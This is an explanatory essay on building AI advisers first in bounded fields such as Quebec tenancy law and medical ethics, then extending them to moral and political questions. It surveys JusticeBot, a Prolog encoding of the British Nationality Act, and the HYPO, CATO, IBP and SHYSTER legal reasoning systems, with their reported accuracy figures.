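# Building an AI Adviser in One Field First and Extending It to Ethics and Politics

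## What does it mean to build an adviser in one field first, and why start with law or medicine?

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends or informs while a person or an institution makes the decision. Researchers began building advisers for law in the 1970s and later tried to build them for ethics. One way to build an adviser on moral and political questions is to start with an easier field, such as tenancy law or medical ethics, where written sources exist and someone can check the answers. The designers get the adviser working there first and widen its scope later.

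This strategy starts with a bounded domain, meaning a field with a limited range of questions, recognised sources and some accepted way to tell good answers from bad. Tenancy law in a single province fits this description fairly well, unlike ethics as a whole.

Most of the systems in this history are either expert systems or language models. An expert system is a program that applies knowledge written down by hand from experts in one field, often as rules of the form "if A, then B". A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. An expert system on tenancy stops when someone asks about rent caps, because it has no knowledge to apply. A language model will usually answer questions about both tenancy and rent caps in the same fluent prose, whether or not anyone has tested it on rent caps.

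### One adviser, three questions

*JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a working adviser on disputes between landlords and tenants in Quebec, which went online in July 2021. Under article 1971 of the Civil Code of Quebec, a landlord may have a lease ended if the tenant is more than three weeks behind with the rent, or if the tenant is frequently late and the landlord suffers serious injury as a result. The three-week test only requires counting days, but "frequently" is harder to apply because the Code doesn't define it. Lawyers use the term "open texture" for the way general words leave borderline cases undecided.

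JusticeBot leaves it to the landlord to decide whether the tenant is frequently late. It displays summaries of up to five cases in which a judge found the tenant frequently late, and up to five in which the judge did not. One judge counted seven late payments in twelve months as frequent, while another did not count two in three months. The landlord compares these cases with their own and answers. If the landlord thinks that the tenant is frequently late and that the lateness has done serious harm, the tool explains that there may be a right to end the lease and shows the outcomes of earlier cases in which judges made the same two findings. Some judges ended the lease, and others ordered the tenant to pay on the first of the month from then on. A final page lists possible next steps, such as seeing a lawyer, settling, or filing a claim with the housing tribunal.

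Suppose a hypothetical later version takes questions in ordinary language. The landlord adds that the tenant has paid rent late seven times this year because her employer pays her late, and that her children go to the school on the corner. The landlord then asks whether it would be wrong to evict her and whether the province should cap rents.

The landlord has now asked a legal question, a moral question and a political question. The legal question is what the local rules allow and what a tribunal would probably order. The moral question is what the landlord ought to do. Even a complete legal answer does not settle this, since people can have a legal right that they ought not to use. The political question is what rule everyone in the province should live under, including those who object to it, which also raises the question of who has the standing to make that rule. The political question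 is partly factual (what a cap does to the supply of flats, for example) and partly about whose interests should weigh more.

These distinctions are not exact. Legal philosophers dispute whether judges can decide hard cases, which accepted rules and precedents do not settle, without making moral judgements. But the tenancy adviser clearly has more material to draw on for legal questions than for moral ones. The Quebec tribunal received almost 64,000 claims in 2021–2022 alone, and JusticeBot's builders had a large collection of its past decisions. Nobody keeps a comparable record of rulings on whether a lawful eviction was morally wrong.

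An adviser can give moral advice without giving a verdict. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, count as advice any exchange that helps a person decide, including one that only points out what to consider. By that definition, the adviser could mention that some judges order punctual payment instead of ending the lease, and ask what the delays really cost the landlord. JusticeBot already does something similar with case law. Someone still has to choose which considerations the adviser raises, though, and a one-sided choice would steer the landlord about as effectively as a verdict.

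The designers partly decide where the first field ends. Engineers of self-driving cars specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, and *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) applies this idea to AI systems confined to one legal domain. But there is no accepted standard for what the legal domains are. One can divide law by subject (bankruptcy, family, immigration) or by the task a lawyer performs, and it is unclear whether case management for real estate law is a domain or part of one.

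Users also bring problems that a narrow adviser does not cover. Over sixty days in 2023, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords who chose a problem from JusticeBot's list chose "Other". Some may have missed the right heading, and others had a problem that the tool did not cover. Westermann and Benyekhlef think the harm is small, because people whose issue falls outside the system spend about thirty seconds on the site. But the share choosing "Other" suggests that whoever runs a narrow adviser will feel some pressure to widen it.

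### Three senses of extension

"Extension" here means moving an adviser beyond its first field, and there are three quite different ways to do that.

A team can reuse the method in another field by supplying new knowledge. JusticeBot's developers planned for this. Legal experts enter rules and case summaries in an editing program, which exports a file for the public website to display, so the website itself is not tied to tenancy. Several more tools were in development by 2023, and its developers think the approach could also serve administrative decisions. But people have to do the reading again for each field. The tenancy tool contains 127 blocks for legal criteria and 146 for conclusions, all based on someone's study of statutes, decisions and public legal information. It is not obvious what experts would read to decide whether an eviction is morally wrong.

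Alternatively, someone can ask an already trained system new kinds of questions. If a company has tuned and tested a language model on tenancy law, a landlord can also ask it about ethics and get an answer without any further work by the company.

Finally, whoever operates an adviser can permit it to answer more questions without necessarily changing the system itself. A housing tribunal that blocks its chatbot from answering any questions about policy could lift that restriction in an afternoon.

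The method, the model and permission to use it each need separate evidence. If a team follows the JusticeBot steps in employment law and gets a good tool, that is some reason to think the steps work wherever experts and decided cases exist. It doesn't show how a language model tuned for tenancy law would handle a question about dismissal. If the language model does well on a test of moral questions, it can probably answer similar questions, but whether a tribunal should let the public rely on it remains open. Permission to use the model would not be evidence that the model or the method works.

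It can also be right to withhold permission from a system that answers well. Almost 90% of JusticeBot's users arrived from the website of the Quebec housing tribunal. The tribunal has to hear landlords and tenants impartially, so it has good reason not to publish views on rent caps, even well-argued ones, beside its claim forms.

Developers could also cover more ground by building separate advisers instead of widening one. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human thinking, notes that the range of AI advisers might widen as the technology develops. It also considers a world in which people consult separate advisers for separate goals and perhaps ask a moral adviser to help them balance the results. The tenancy adviser would then deal only with tenancy, but someone would still have to build the moral adviser and decide where to start.

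### Why begin narrowly?

The main reason to start with law or medicine is that people can find the adviser's mistakes. If the tenancy adviser gives the wrong number of weeks, anyone with a copy of the Code can see it. The ground truth, meaning the answers testers treat as correct, comes from outside the system. JusticeBot's builders can also keep checking the tool against case law, because each new decision an expert reads either follows a path already in the tool or exposes a gap. In bedbug disputes, for instance, they found judges asking questions that the legislation does not mention, such as whether the landlord responded quickly and whether the tenant cooperated with the treatment.

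Experts also tend to agree more inside a well-developed field, which provides answers to test an adviser against. Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that disagreement in ethics runs no deeper than in other areas of knowledge. They say people overrate disagreement among moral philosophers, who often reach the same conclusion from different theories. They may be right about ethics at large, but an adviser needs agreement about the cases that users actually bring. General agreement that one should not cause gratuitous suffering does not help the landlord much.

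The same authors grant that law and medicine have credentials, while moral experts have no comparable qualification. They do not consider this a decisive objection, because one can consult several people, look at the reasons they give, and see how those who took their advice have fared. But the lack of credentials makes testing slower and more contestable. A developer who wants a hundred tenancy answers marked can hire housing lawyers. If the answers are about the ethics of eviction, the developer has to decide who is fit to mark them, and people who dislike the marks will question that decision.

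Another reason to start with an adviser in a field like this is that people have a chance to catch its mistakes before they do damage. A landlord who wrongly concludes that the tenant is "frequently late" must still file a claim, and a judge will look at the facts. Strictly speaking, this is a merit of advising rather than of starting narrowly, since a person must also act on a moral adviser's advice before anyone is evicted. But a legal field adds people who are equipped to catch the error. The protection is still incomplete. The JusticeBot paper acknowledges that a user who misjudges a vague criterion may get inaccurate information at the end. And a tenant who wrongly comes to believe that she has no case may simply move out, so that no judge ever sees the mistake.

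Starting in a narrow field also lets developers test a method before extending it, though the value of a test depends on what it measures. JusticeBot was used more than 20,000 times, and 35 people answered its survey. Of these, 63% felt they had the information they needed to understand their situation, 66% felt they understood their possible next steps, and 89% would recommend the tool. These results are encouraging, but satisfied users may still have misunderstood the law, and the 35 volunteers are a small sample who probably liked the tool more than most users did. A trial that could support extending the method would need to compare the tool's output with the tribunal's later decisions.

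These reasons suggest that the first stage will go well, but they do not by themselves make the later stages easier. Designers choose the field because it has checkable answers and agreement among experts, which are the properties most likely to be missing in ethics and politics. If an adviser does well on late rent because there are many decisions about late rent, its success is weak evidence that it will do well on rent caps. The evidence is stronger if the adviser succeeds because its designers found a sound way to handle reasons and compare cases. Defending the strategy therefore depends largely on telling these two explanations apart.

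### Law, medicine and the other candidates

The case for law starts with its sources. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, though their aim is for AI systems themselves to comply with legal rules and borrow legal methods of interpretation. Institutions make the rules in public, and a political community accepts those institutions as legitimate, meaning that they have the standing to settle a question for others. Officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Disputes test what the rules mean, and precedent fills in the gaps over time. People who disagree about whether an act is right can often still find out, through a formal process, whether it is lawful. Appeals add to this case, because a party who thinks a decision is mistaken can often take it to a higher body, which gives a wrong answer in the record some chance of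 being corrected.

The formal process is probably the most valuable item on that list for an adviser, because it produces answers to check the adviser against without people first having to agree on morality. However, Kolt and colleagues are describing law in democracies under the rule of law, when legal institutions work properly, and plenty of law falls short of that. They also treat obeying the law as the minimum for good behaviour. The adviser's legal knowledge can therefore establish what the landlord is permitted to do, but most of the moral question is about what the landlord should do within those limits.

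Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, began with medicine. Their method requires cases on which ethicists already agree. A program works out from these cases how to weigh prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. This work produced MedEthEx, an adviser on patients who refuse treatment. Anderson and Anderson explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that biomedical ethics arose because doctors, nurses, insurers, hospital ethics boards and medical researchers had pressing problems to resolve. They discussed specific cases at length and came to agree on many of them. The field also has a short, well-known list of principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, promoting the patient's welfare, and justice.

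The Andersons also chose medicine because its aim, the best possible health of the patient, is easy to defend. A business may aim to make as much money as possible, and a lawyer may have to serve a client who is guilty or does not deserve to win. In those fields, ethics limits how people pursue an aim that may itself be dubious. In the tenancy example, an adviser whose job is to help the landlord get the tenant out could be very good at law and still be a poor foundation for an adviser on ethics. JusticeBot partly avoids this problem because it informs both landlords and tenants (65% of its users over the sixty days were tenants) without arguing for either.

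The argument has two weaknesses. Health cannot be the only aim in medicine, because then there would be no dilemma when a competent adult refuses treatment, and that is the dilemma the Andersons worked on. The Andersons also partly assumed the consensus. They took the answers they treated as correct from one published discussion, by Buchanan and Brock, and believed that bioethicists in general would agree with it.

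Medicine has one clear advantage as a route to ethics. An adviser on refusals of treatment deals with moral questions from the start, whereas a tenancy adviser deals with legal ones. To answer the question about the eviction, the medical adviser would have to move to a new subject and the legal adviser to a new kind of question, and it's not clear which step is longer. Anderson and Anderson expect that medicine, business, journalism, law and sport may each need a different set of duties, so even a method that transfers would need new content in each field. They also think we should probably limit machines to activities where moral consensus exists. Taken strictly, that would rule out a verdict on rent caps for a long time.

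An adviser could also start with professional codes. Engineering has written codes of ethics and a review board that works through particular cases, so it has sources and worked examples somewhat as law does, and its questions are moral ones. But a code for engineers covers only what an engineer owes to clients, employers and the public, so it doesn't apply to the landlord, who belongs to no such profession.

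Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, is pessimistic about using artificial moral agents, systems that make moral decisions on their own, outside restricted fields. Graff argues that moral competence depends on a practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how, and that no finite set of rules can capture it. A rule-based system will therefore miss things, especially in personal relationships, where the history between two people may matter a great deal. A system that learns from examples is more flexible, but it may generalise from them in ways any human would find absurd. And because it does not share our biology or upbringing, we lack the usual signs that it has understood the point. This leaves domains where designers can list nearly all the features that might matter and state without exceptions how they matter.

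Graff suggests finding such domains by looking for decisions that someone makes on behalf of a public body and in which we do not want personal discretion, such as disaster triage. When there are too few resources for all the injured, most countries already allocate them by checklist or decision tree, at least partly so that the choice does not depend on the moral intuitions of whoever is on duty. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the risk of limiting discretion too much. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, most of whom had made innocent administrative errors. Several parliamentarians and journalists concluded that officials had relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to assess individual cases.

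Graff offers these as heuristics and allows exceptions in both directions. Driving may call for discretion, for example, yet self-driving cars might still be worth having for the lives they save. The conclusion applies only partly to advisers, because an adviser leaves the discretion with a person. A field that is unfit for an autonomous agent may still suit a system that lays out considerations, provided the person exercises that discretion and does not just click through.

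Tenancy law is a mixed case by Graff's test. Counting late payments is mechanical, but a Quebec judge can order punctual payment instead of ending the lease, and most people would presumably want the judge to have that choice. The landlord's moral question fits the test less well because it is a private decision about a relationship with a history. An office that calculates the legal maximum rent for a given flat is doing the sort of impersonal public task Graff has in mind, but deciding whether to cap rents at all is nothing like triage.

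The table below is a rough comparison of the candidates. The entries on agreement and discretion in particular are matters of judgement.

| Criterion | Tenancy law | Biomedical ethics | Engineering ethics | Disaster triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written sources | Statutes and decisions | General principles, case discussions | Professional code | Checklists, decision trees |
| Worked cases | Very many, with reasons | Many | Some, from review boards | Few with full reasons |
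| Expert agreement | High on routine points, lower on vague terms | Fairly high on familiar dilemmas | Higher where the code is specific | High once a protocol exists |
| Correction of errors | Appeal | Further debate, ethics boards | Review board | Revision of the protocol |
| Defensible aim | Depends on the client | Yes, though health can conflict with choice | Mostly, within the client's project | Yes |
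| Little need for discretion | In part | No | In part | Yes |

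## How did the early legal advisers get from facts to advice?

JusticeBot applies a rule to the three-week test and uses past cases to help with the word "frequently". In the 1980s, rules and cases were the basis of two separate designs for a legal adviser. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, describes a prominent example of each. A rule-based program applied the British Nationality Act, while HYPO argued about American trade secrets by comparing a new case with decided ones, a method called case-based reasoning. Each design leaves a different part of the work to a person.

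### Rules: the British Nationality Act

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* describes how Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated most of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program consists largely of statements of the form "A if B and C". To establish A, the computer looks for a statement with A as its conclusion and then tries to establish B and C in the same way. It carries on until it reaches something it can look up or calculate, or something only the user can supply.

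The Act suited the experiment because it was fairly self-contained. It was also new, so in the summer of 1983 there were no court decisions on it to take into account.

Section 1(1) of the Act deals with people born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the mother or father is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In simplified notation, the rule looks like this:

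```
becomes_citizen(X, D)  if  birthplace(X, UK)
                       and birthdate(X, D)
                       and D is 1 January 1983 or later
                       and qualifying_parent(X, D)

qualifying_parent(X, D)  if  parent(Z, X) and is_citizen(Z, D)
qualifying_parent(X, D)  if  parent(Z, X) and is_settled(Z, D)
```

X and Z stand for any two people and D for any date. A parent qualifies by meeting either of two conditions, so each condition has its own rule.

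Suppose a user wants to know whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backwards from that conclusion. It asks when and where Peter was born, and the user answers 3 May 1983, in the UK. Peter also needs a qualifying parent, so the program asks for his father's name, and the user enters William. William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot apply to him. But another section gave citizenship to people who, just before the Act came into force, were citizens of the "UK and Colonies" with a right to live in the UK. The user confirms that William met both conditions. After checking that Peter had not since lost his citizenship, the program answers that he was a citizen under section 1(1). At any point the user can ask why the program needs a fact or how it reached a conclusion, and it displays the relevant rule.

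William's right to live in the UK depends on an earlier statute, the Immigration Act 1971, which is not in the program. Someone who knows that law has to type in the answer.

The program can do less with vague terms. The Act requires "good character" in some places and "sufficient knowledge of English" in others, and defines neither. When the program reaches a term like this, it has no further rule to apply, so it assumes that the person meets the condition and includes the condition in its answer. The user learns that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This is accurate, but it doesn't help someone whose application depends on a criminal record. Sergot and colleagues could have added rules of thumb from earlier decisions, but deliberately left them out.

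They treated official discretion in a similar way. One provision lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. The program has one rule for the normal limit and another that applies if the Secretary of State extends it. The user can learn that this choice exists and what follows from it, but gets no advice on how the Secretary of State should make it.

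Even clearly written provisions caused trouble. Section 1(2) treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK as having a qualifying parent unless the contrary is shown. Prolog normally treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails, which works well for most exceptions in the Act. But nobody knows who the abandoned baby's parents are, so the program cannot prove that one of them qualifies. If it then concludes that neither does, it denies citizenship to the babies whom the section protects. Sergot and colleagues got round the problem by putting the question about the parents to the user. They could see that the first version was wrong because the section's intention is plain.

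Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The whole Act came to about 500 rules, of which about 150 were running by December. The team tried the program on a limited number of real and invented people and never meant it for public use, so there is no accuracy rate. The experiment shows that one person can turn a statute into a working program fairly quickly, provided someone else deals with the vague terms.

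Anne Gardner's program, from her 1984 Stanford thesis, was meant to identify when legal rules alone could not settle a question. It dealt with offer and acceptance in contract law, that is, whether an exchange of messages has produced a contract. The program applied the rules as far as they went and then checked stored examples. If the examples supported one answer, it treated the question as easy. If they supported different answers, or if the rules conflicted, it marked the question as hard and left it open. An adviser on any subject could use this ability to decide when to stop. But the result depends on which examples are stored, so a question can look easy only because nobody has entered a case on the other side.

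### Cases: HYPO and the three-step argument

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, who built HYPO, started from decided cases in American trade secrets law. *HYPO'S legacy* (Bench-Capon, 2017) introduces papers on the system's considerable influence. In a trade secrets case, a company, the plaintiff, complains that a competitor, the defendant, took valuable information that the company had tried to keep secret. The defendant typically replies that the information was available from legitimate sources or that it developed the information independently.

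Cases can be hard to compare because their facts may look nothing alike. Bench-Capon mentions a line of decisions in which courts treated a scaffold, a lift, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. HYPO therefore compares cases along "dimensions", which are legally relevant aspects that the program derives from the facts. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret, and each further disclosure strengthens the defendant's position. Another grades the plaintiff's security measures on eight levels. HYPO has 33 stored cases and thirteen dimensions, and Bench-Capon and colleagues count ten of the dimensions as simply yes or no.

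The dispute between USM and Marson Fastener, decided in Massachusetts in 1979, shows how HYPO gets from facts to arguments. The main question was whether USM had done enough to protect its secrets about manufacturing rivets. Five of HYPO's dimensions apply to the case.

HYPO first retrieves every stored case that shares at least one of these dimensions. It then orders them by closeness without counting or weighting the dimensions. One precedent is closer than another only if it shares all the dimensions that the other shares, plus at least one more. Space Aero shares three dimensions with USM's case and Automated Systems shares two, but neither is closer, because Automated Systems' two are not both among Space Aero's three. This leaves Space Aero, Automated Systems and a third case, Crown Industries, as equally good candidates. The plaintiff won only in Space Aero.

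The program then produces an argument for USM, a reply for Marson and a rejoinder for USM.

1. USM cites Space Aero, as a similar case in which the plaintiff won.
2. Marson points out that USM disclosed its secrets to outsiders, whereas the plaintiff in Space Aero did not. It also cites Automated Systems and Crown Industries, in which the defendant won.
3. USM replies that its security measures set it apart from Crown Industries. If the program can find a case in which the plaintiff won despite at least as many disclosures, USM cites this as well, to show that the disclosures are not fatal.

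The dimensions can also be used to construct hypothetical cases, which gave HYPO its name. For example, one can vary the number of outsiders who knew the secret, keep the other USM facts the same, and see at what point the argument would favor the other side. Bench-Capon thinks the final system used hypotheticals less than one might have hoped.

HYPO leaves the user to judge which side has the better argument. This is sensible, because an adviser can be useful without giving a verdict. But HYPO can only raise considerations for which it has a dimension. If its builders overlooked a consideration, neither side's argument will include it, and even a user who reads both carefully will not notice the omission.

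### CATO and the move to factors

Ashley moved to Pittsburgh and built CATO there with his student Vincent Aleven. To teach law students how to distinguish cases, they replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a recurring type of fact that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side, and 148 cases. HYPO's eight levels of security became two factors: the plaintiff took some security measures, which favours the plaintiff, or took none, which favours the defendant.

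This makes cases easy to compare, because each one is a list of factors. Suppose the student represents a defendant and the other side has cited a precedent that the plaintiff won. The useful differences are plaintiff factors that appear only in the precedent and defendant factors that appear only in the student's own case. The other differences make the plaintiff's position stronger than it was in the precedent, so the student should not bring them up.

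CATO also groups factors under more general headings, which helps each side argue about whether a difference between two cases matters. For example, the defendant in the precedent may have used invasive techniques to get the information, while the defendant in the new case did not. The plaintiff can play down this difference if the new defendant used deception, because both factors fall under the heading of questionable means. If the new case has no factor under that heading, the defendant can emphasise the difference.

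The drawback of this simplification is that someone has to decide which factors are present before CATO can start. One factor is that competitors could reverse-engineer the information, or work it out by taking the product apart. As Bench-Capon notes, almost anything can be reverse-engineered by someone with enough skill and time, so the person coding the case has to decide whether information that would take an expert several years to work out should count as reverse-engineerable. Two lawyers might well argue about that in court, but CATO has no way to include their argument because it starts from the finished list of factors.

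### When a precedent binds

Factors make it possible to state exactly when a past case settles a new one. In 1998, Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed how to rewrite a precedent as rules. Suppose the plaintiff won a case with plaintiff factors P and defendant factors D. Then P is a reason to decide for the plaintiff, D is a reason to decide for the defendant, and the outcome shows that P outweighed D.

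Now take a new case with plaintiff factors P′ and defendant factors D′. The precedent binds the new case in the plaintiff's favour if

P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D.

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The plaintiff must have every factor that helped the plaintiff in the precedent, and the defendant must have no factor that the precedent lacked. The new case is then at least as strong for the plaintiff as the precedent, which the plaintiff won. The rule works in reverse for precedents that the defendant won.

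The following cases are invented, but the factors are CATO's.

| Case | Plaintiff factors | Defendant factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Defendant agreed not to disclose; plaintiff took security measures | Competitors knew the information; it was obtainable elsewhere | Plaintiff won |
| Case A | Defendant agreed not to disclose; plaintiff took security measures; defendant bribed an employee | Information was obtainable elsewhere | Bound: plaintiff should win |
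| Case B | Defendant agreed not to disclose; plaintiff took security measures | Information was obtainable elsewhere; defendant reverse-engineered it | No answer |

In case A, the plaintiff has every argument that the earlier plaintiff had, and can also point to a bribe. The defendant has only one of the two arguments that failed in the earlier case. A court that decided for this defendant would contradict the precedent.

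In case B, the defendant took the product apart and worked out the secret. The court in the precedent never had to weigh that fact, so D′ is not contained in D and the rule does not settle the case. The precedent leaves the court free to decide for either side.

Most conceivable cases can remain open, as Case B does, even in a field with many precedents. Thirteen factors can form 2¹³ = 8,192 different sets, so with thirteen for each side there are 8,192 × 8,192 possible combinations, or about 67 million. Our precedent binds any case that has both of its plaintiff factors, whatever other plaintiff factors are present, and no defendant factors beyond its own two. That makes 2¹¹ × 2² = 8,192 combinations, or one in every 8,192. Even if each of CATO's 148 cases covered that many combinations and none overlapped, together they would settle less than 2% of the total. The share of real disputes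 they settle could be much higher, since many combinations will never occur.

The rule also assumes that an extra factor never hurts the side it favours. Bench-Capon points out that this may not hold in general, although it holds for CATO's factors.

The philosopher John Horty proposed a way to apply each precedent to more cases. The court may not have needed every factor on the plaintiff's side to reach its decision. If its reason was the security measures alone, then they outweigh D by themselves, and the precedent also binds cases in which the defendant never agreed to keep the secret, as long as the defendant has no new factor. But someone has to work out the court's reason. Even when that reason is known, case B remains open because its new factor favors the defendant.

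### Ranking the purposes behind the factors

Donald Berman and Carole Hafner criticised HYPO for ignoring the purposes of the law, the stage a case had reached in the courts, and the order in which decisions came. HYPO's precedents run from 1845 to 1980 and come from several states, and the program treats them all alike.

Berman and Hafner made their point about purpose with three disputes over wild animals. In Pierson v Post (New York, 1805), a man hunting a fox lost his case against another man who stepped in and killed it. In Keeble v Hickergill (England, 1707), the owner of a duck pond won against a neighbour who had frightened the ducks away. In Young v Hitchens (England, 1844), a fisherman who had almost closed his net around a shoal of pilchards lost his case against a rival who got in and took them.

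None of the three plaintiffs had possession of the animals. Listing further factors, such as that the duck owner was earning a living on his own land, doesn't explain why they should outweigh his lack of possession. The purposes of the law offer an explanation. Requiring possession keeps disputes few, because it is usually clear who has caught an animal. Protecting people's livelihoods encourages useful work. The duck owner's livelihood and his rights over his land outweighed the benefits of a simple rule, whereas the fox hunter, who was only out for sport, had no livelihood at stake. In the pilchard case both men were fishing for a living, so protecting livelihoods favoured neither of them and the simple rule decided the case.

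Trevor Bench-Capon (whose survey this section has been using) and Sartor turned this idea into a procedure. Each factor is linked to a value, a social purpose that a court promotes when it decides for the side the factor favours. The procedure uses past outcomes to find which sets of factors courts preferred to others, then replaces the factors with their values to get a ranking of values. This ranking is used to decide between sets of factors that no court has yet compared. The two sides can take turns extending the resulting theory until it favours them, stopping when neither can find an extension that changes the outcome.

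We can use the procedure to decide case B. Later work on CATO's factors used five values, including respect for confidentiality agreements, reasonable efforts to keep a secret, and the use of legitimate methods. The plaintiff factors in our precedent fall under agreements and reasonable efforts, while both defendant factors concern legitimate ways to get the information. Because the plaintiff won, we can infer that agreements and efforts together outrank legitimate methods. Reverse engineering is also a legitimate method, so the plaintiff should win case B.

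That answer is open to challenge. In the precedent, the defendant could have got the information lawfully, while in case B the defendant actually did. The second fact seems a much stronger point, but the difference is lost when both facts are reduced to the value "legitimate methods". Bench-Capon recognises the problem and asks whether slightly promoting a more important value should outweigh strongly promoting a less important one. Some researchers have responded by giving factors different strengths, which brings back something like HYPO's dimensions. Ranking values may also be the wrong method in some fields. When American courts decide whether police may search a car without a warrant, they weigh privacy against urgency, and neither value always comes first.

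Value-based models bring the legal adviser much closer to moral questions because they explicitly rank purposes by importance. But the ranking comes from the courts. The theory treats judges as representing society, and it allows the ranking to change between times and places, which can explain why courts have decided similar cases differently. A lawyer can use the model to see how the courts seem to rank confidentiality and free competition, which helps predict a decision. Past decisions can't establish, however, whether the courts are right to rank them that way.

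### How well did the programs predict?

The best measured results come from IBP (Issue-Based Prediction), which Stefanie Brüninghaus built with Ashley. IBP sorts CATO's factors under five issues from the Restatement of Torts, an authoritative summary of American law. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that there were efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant either got it by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship. IBP works out which side the factors favour on each issue and combines the answers. It gives special treatment to "knock-out" factors, which are very strongly associated with winning, and skips issues raised only by weak factors.

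Bench-Capon reports that IBP predicted 91.8% of 184 cases correctly, though a table in the same survey lists 170 correct out of 186, or 91.4%. An ordinary machine-learning program that derived its own rules from the coded cases scored 88%. CATO scored about 77% and HYPO 68%, although neither was designed to predict outcomes.

HYPO's low score is mostly due to abstentions. According to the table, it got 127 cases right and 9 wrong, and made no prediction in the other 50. It was right in 93% of the cases it answered, slightly more often than IBP. IBP answered 49 more cases than HYPO, with 43 more right and 6 more wrong. Someone deciding whether to sue may prefer to have IBP's extra predictions or to hear that the precedents don't settle the matter. An adviser's score should probably always be reported with the number of questions it declined.

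The machine-learning program had no account of the issues in trade secrets law, yet it came within four percentage points of IBP, which suggests that much of the success came from the factors themselves. People had supplied those factors after reading the decisions. Brüninghaus and Ashley also built SMILE, a program designed to find the factors in a written summary of a case. When IBP made its predictions from the factors SMILE found, accuracy was closer to 70%, about twenty percentage points lower than with factors supplied by people.

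Later work supports the same conclusion. Most of the coded cases never became available to other researchers, so later programs were tested on only 32. AGATHA, which automates the value-based procedure, got 30 of them right. A program that used dimensions got 31 right, but only after its developers corrected the factors in two cases that it had got wrong. Both corrections may have been justified. But each of the 32 cases accounts for about three percentage points of accuracy, and developers could easily look harder for coding errors in the cases where their program failed.

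All these results come from a single field. Popple (1993) tested one program, SHYSTER, in four fields. SHYSTER predicts an outcome by finding the nearest precedent. A legal expert describes each leading case by its answers to a fixed set of questions, and the program measures the distance between those answers and the answers for the new case. It then writes a report that uses the nearest cases to support its prediction and addresses those with a different outcome.

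One of the four fields was the law on lost property, for which SHYSTER used ten questions, such as whether the finder occupied the premises and whether anyone had tried to trace the owner. In one leading case, a soldier found a brooch on top of a window frame in a house that the army had requisitioned. He handed it to the police, who later gave it to the owner of the house. The owner sold it, and the court decided for the soldier. SHYSTER represents that case as the answers to the ten questions and the result. The other fields were the authorisation of copyright infringement, the difference between employees and independent contractors, and the duty of public bodies to follow fair procedures, which lawyers call natural justice.

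Popple tested SHYSTER on several invented cases and 17 decided ones: one on lost property, four on copyright, four on employment and eight on natural justice. Popple concludes that it was "exceptionally good" at predicting results and fairly good at choosing cases for its arguments. This is the developer's own assessment, and 17 cases across four fields are too few to establish much about any one field. The tests were at least demanding, since disputes that reach a published judgment tend to be difficult.

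Natural justice is the most relevant of the four fields here, because the judges in those cases were openly concerned with policy. SHYSTER's results there were good overall but less consistent than in the other fields. Popple also describes how another researcher, Mendelson, tried to apply HYPO's dimensions to government appeals in American criminal cases. The attempt failed, and Mendelson blamed the law in that area for being unsettled, conflicting and heavily dependent on the facts. Popple thinks natural justice has the same characteristics, so SHYSTER's relative success is some evidence that a simpler method can handle them.

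### What had to be written again for each field

These projects were extensions in the sense that they reused a method with new knowledge. The parts that carried over were general: the way Prolog works back from a conclusion, the pattern of argument, reply and rejoinder, the rule for when a precedent binds, and SHYSTER's measure of distance. Rissland's group went on to apply the HYPO approach to tax deductions for home offices and to personal bankruptcy, and Ashley later used case comparison in ethics with a program called Truth-Teller.

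Knowledge coded for one field of law could not be reused in another. A factor such as "defendant bribed an employee" is no use in a dispute about late rent. For each new field, people had to decide which considerations are relevant and which side each one favours, and then read the decisions and code them. CATO's 148 cases required this work, and IBP's builders had to code another 36 for their evaluation. SHYSTER's special language for describing a field made the task easier, but a legal expert still had to supply the description. Popple wrote three of the four descriptions with help from specialist lawyers. Two of the lawyers said the exercise had improved their understanding of the subject, and one found employment law more systematic than she had expected.

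Sergot and colleagues point out that the hardest part of building most expert systems is getting knowledge out of an expert's head, and that this problem almost disappears with legislation because the knowledge is already on paper. In separate projects, their group went on to encode part of the Immigration Act, a company's pension rules and the regulations for government grants to industry.

Even within one statute, adding later sections to a program could mean changing rules already written. The nationality program first treated being someone's parent as a permanent fact. Later sections of the Act say that a man is legally the father only of his legitimate children, and that children can become legitimate when their parents marry. The program therefore needed to know whether someone was a parent on a given date, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents. Once there were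 hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found it largely a matter of luck whether a small change would be easy or would force them to restructure the program.

SHYSTER has similar limits. Adding a new decision or removing an outdated one is easy, but a larger change in the law may require new questions, which someone then has to answer for every case already in the system.

Evaluative words were a problem for all these systems. SHYSTER's copyright questions include whether the accused took reasonable steps to prevent the infringement. Popple thought it would probably be impossible to define "reasonable" for the program, so he left the question to the user, who was meant to be a lawyer. He added that a definition that worked for copyright might be wrong in another area of law. A team that extends such an adviser to ethics would face the same difficulty with most ethical terms, and could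 not count on the user to know the answers.

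## What happened when these methods were taken into ethics?

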